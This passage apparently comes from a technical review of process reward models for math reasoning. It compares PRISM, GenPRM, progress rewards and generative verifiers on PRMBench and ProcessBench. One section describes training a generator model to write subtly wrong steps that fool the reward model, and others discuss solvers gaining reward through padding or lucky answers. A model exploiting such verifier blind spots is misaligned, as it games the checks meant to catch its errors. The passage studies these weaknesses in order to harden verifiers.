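The larger data set did little when the PRM graded each step separately, so the comparison itself matters. But a loss that depends only on the gap between scores doesn't set their overall level, so false positives at a cut-off of 0.5 could fall just because all scores sink. PRISM also had the better balance of errors when the two PRMs were compared at many cut-offs, which suggests that it does tell the steps apart better.

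Scores improved most for steps in the wrong place. The score for circular reasoning rose from 55.0 to 66.0, missing premises from 57.7 to 62.4, and redundancy from 49.1 to 53.5. The score for contradictions stayed at about 67, and the score for confidently stated errors fell from 78.5 to 75.6. Most of the improvement on circular reasoning can't come from the early steps, because a version trained without them scored 63.2.

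For an average PRMBench solution, PRISM reduces accepted wrong steps from about 1.5 to 1.0 but increases rejected correct steps from about 0.5 to 1.4. PRISM justifies this trade-off by its best-of-N ceiling, but that argument is weaker for a PRM that makes both kinds of mistake.

The tradeoff looks worse on natural errors. After three stages of training, the PRM found 58.5% of the errors in OlympiadBench solutions, up from 54.6%, but accepted only 72.6% of the error-free solutions, down from 85.5%. F1 fell from 66.7 to 64.8. Average F1 across ProcessBench's four collections fell by less than a point.

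PRISM did better in use, picking more right answers than the original PRM, with gains of up to 33% in best-of-N and 22% in guided search. However, the MATH500 comparisons used only 100 problems, so each problem changes the score by one percentage point.

### Training against an opponent

PRISM works with a fixed set of wrong steps. Juneja and colleagues instead train a second model, the generator, to produce new errors that the PRM will accept. Both start from Llama-3.1-8B. The generator receives a correct step from a solution to a MATH problem and rewrites it:

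| Result | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step, PRM accepts it | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong step, PRM rejects it | 0 | +1 |
| Step still correct, PRM accepts it | −1 | +1 |
| Step still correct, PRM rejects it | −1 | −1 |

A rule-based program checks whether the generator's new step is wrong by comparing its formulas, numbers and units with those in the original step. Half of the PRM's training steps are correct originals. The rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM keeps catching the errors it was trained on earlier.

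In one published example, the generator's errors become subtler during training. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all odd faces double, and if it is even, all even faces halve. The task is to find the chance of rolling a 2 on the second roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it correctly found that the chance is 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but it averaged the two to get 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the right answer is 2/9.

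The researchers used the PRM to guide four solvers, with 12 to 120 billion parameters, on five problem sets. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier PRM in their comparison, but a plain average of the published results gives only about 2.3. On MATH500, whose problems most resemble the training data, the new PRM tied with the earlier one for one solver and did slightly worse for the other three. Training took 72 GPU-hours instead of 60.

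These tests count final answers, so they are weak evidence of how many wrong steps the PRM accepts. More direct evidence comes from part of PRM800K's test set, where this PRM agreed with human labels more often than the PRMs it was compared with. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with this PRM as the reward also improved from 76.8% to 86.8% on MATH500, with no sign of the collapse into filler that other PRMs have caused.

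The method targets fluent but invalid inferences. It does not address restatements, because the generator loses a point whenever its step is true. The PRM also still accepts some steps that ignore a theorem's conditions. In one example, it accepted a proof that applied the alternating series test to a series whose signs don't alternate from term to term. In another, it accepted a use of Jensen's inequality, which requires a concave function, although the function was concave on only part of the relevant range. The researchers suspect that the generator rarely produces such errors.

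### Scoring progress

A progress score directly addresses the overrating of steps that make no progress. With Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards, the restatement in the discount problem gets no reward because it leaves the value at 0.70.

Adding up such rewards doesn't favor padding either. If V₀ is the value at the start and V₁ to Vₙ are the values after each of n steps, the total is

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀

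The intermediate values cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last values. Three extra restatements add nothing to it, whereas they could add almost 3 if each step were scored for validity.

The same cancellation means that an error carries no net penalty if the solver repairs it. If the false reversal lowers the value from 0.70 to 0.10 and the solver then notices the mistake and starts again, the solution loses 0.60 and regains 0.60. The wrong step does get a low score of its own, but only if the continuing model has trouble recovering. If that model recovers 60% of the time and makes four attempts, its chance of at least one success falls only from 0.992 to 0.974, so the error lowers the score by 0.018, hardly more than a restatement would. A step that reaches 50 by luck also earns as much as the equation.

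*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns progress into a yes-or-no training label. It divides the value after a step by the value before it and labels the step correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. The table applies this rule to the discount problem.

| Next step | Value after it | Change | Ratio | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | Correct |
| Equation | 0.95 | +0.25 | 1.36 | Correct |
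| Lucky 50 | 0.95 | +0.25 | 1.36 | Correct |
| False reversal, rarely repaired | 0.10 | −0.60 | 0.14 | Wrong |
| False reversal, usually repaired | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.86 | Correct |

This rule improves on ordinary hard labels, which would accept the rarely repaired error 57% of the time with eight rollouts. But it loses the main advantage of a progress score, because the restatement gets the same label as the equation. A run of small errors can also pass. Three steps that each keep 80% of the value would each be accepted, although together they cut the chance of success almost in half.

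Requiring the ratio to exceed 1 would in principle exclude restatements, but Zhao and colleagues found this gave poor results. Sampling noise is a likely reason. If a step leaves the value at 0.50, and the value is estimated with 64 rollouts before the step and 64 after, the measured ratio falls below 1 nearly half the time but below 0.8 only about one time in ten. Even the looser rule needs many rollouts. Zhao and colleagues used 32 to 128 per step, depending on the problem's difficulty, while *Math-Shepherd* used eight.

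### Verifiers that write out a check

GenPRM also changes how the PRM judges each step. The PRM writes an analysis and a short Python program, runs the program, reads the output and then answers "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability of "Yes", and the user can average it over several independent checks.

In the discount problem, a program that takes 20% off 48 would return 38.40 and expose the false reversal. A program that calculates 20% of 40 would return 8 and show that the answer of 50 was reached by luck. A missing premise is harder to catch. If the problem limits the discount to $8, a program that only solves 0.8p = 40 will confirm the wrong answer of 50.

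Zhao and colleagues had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, produce the training examples by writing analyses and programs for solutions to MATH problems. They discarded about 51% of the candidates because the progress labels did not match a judging model's verdicts. Trained on the remaining 23,000 examples, the 7-billion-parameter version beat all earlier PRMs with fewer than 72 billion parameters on ProcessBench. It also beat Qwen-PRM-72B when it checked each step several times.

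On PRMBench, *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* found a much less favorable balance. The table shows the shares of correct and wrong steps that several PRMs accept. The gap between the two shares would be zero for a PRM that guessed and 100 percentage points for a perfect one.

| PRM | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% | 26.1 points |
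| The same, with planning data | 92.8% | 60.8% | 32.0 |
| The same, with PRISM | 87.3% | 47.1% | 40.2 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% | 34.2 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% | 26.2 |

By this measure, GenPRM-7B is stricter than Qwen-PRM-7B but no better at telling correct steps from wrong ones. It catches 73.9% of the wrong steps, but only about one in five of the steps it rejects is wrong. ThinkPRM-7B, another generative verifier, catches 50.9% of the wrong steps, but more than a third of the steps it rejects are wrong, and its gap is wider. The gap depends on the cut-off, however, so raising the cut-off might widen the gap for a lenient PRM.

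The GenPRM figures may also be unrepresentative, since Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report a much higher PRMScore for a model of the same name. The way solutions are split into steps could affect the score. GenPRM's developers trained it on solutions with numbered steps because they thought splitting at blank lines made steps too small, so PRMBench's steps may be shorter than those it was trained on.

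The generative verifier from Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, which can read ahead in the solution, has the highest PRMScore from 2026, at 74.6, compared with 68.0 for PRISM. On ProcessBench, that verifier's average F1 is 75.8, below the 78.3 that Qwen-PRM-72B reached in 2025 without generating any text.

Written checks make scoring much slower. Choosing among eight solutions of ten steps each takes 80 written checks, or 640 if the verifier checks every step eight times, while an ordinary PRM reads each solution once. The extra checks don't catch restatements unless the verifier also has to identify what each step contributes. Checking a restatement such as "The shirt costs 40 after a 20% discount" will only confirm that it is true.

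### Reading the solver's internal state

In *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, Han, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model, with about 46 million parameters, that uses a solver's attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, and its internal representation of each token. They argue that a solver can produce the same text through different internal computations, which a reward model given only the text can't distinguish.

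The network is called a process reward model, but it gives one score to a whole solution, so it can't identify an overrated step. It was trained to rank solutions with right answers above solutions with wrong ones, so there are no step labels to correct. This training doesn't penalize a solution that reached the correct answer, 50, by luck.

It may still help against padding. Han and colleagues had another language model rate 1,200 solutions from each of two solvers. Among solutions with wrong answers, the network's scores rose with the rating for avoiding repetition (correlations of 0.50 and 0.42). Among solutions with right answers, the scores were almost unrelated to length but rose moderately with the overall quality of the reasoning (0.40 and 0.36).

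When the researchers added the network's score to the usual reward for right answers, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by an average of 2.88 percentage points, but the average accuracy of a single attempt rose by only about 0.8 points. The effect on length was inconsistent. The larger solver's typical solution became 17% shorter with one training method, but the smaller solver's became 22% longer with another.
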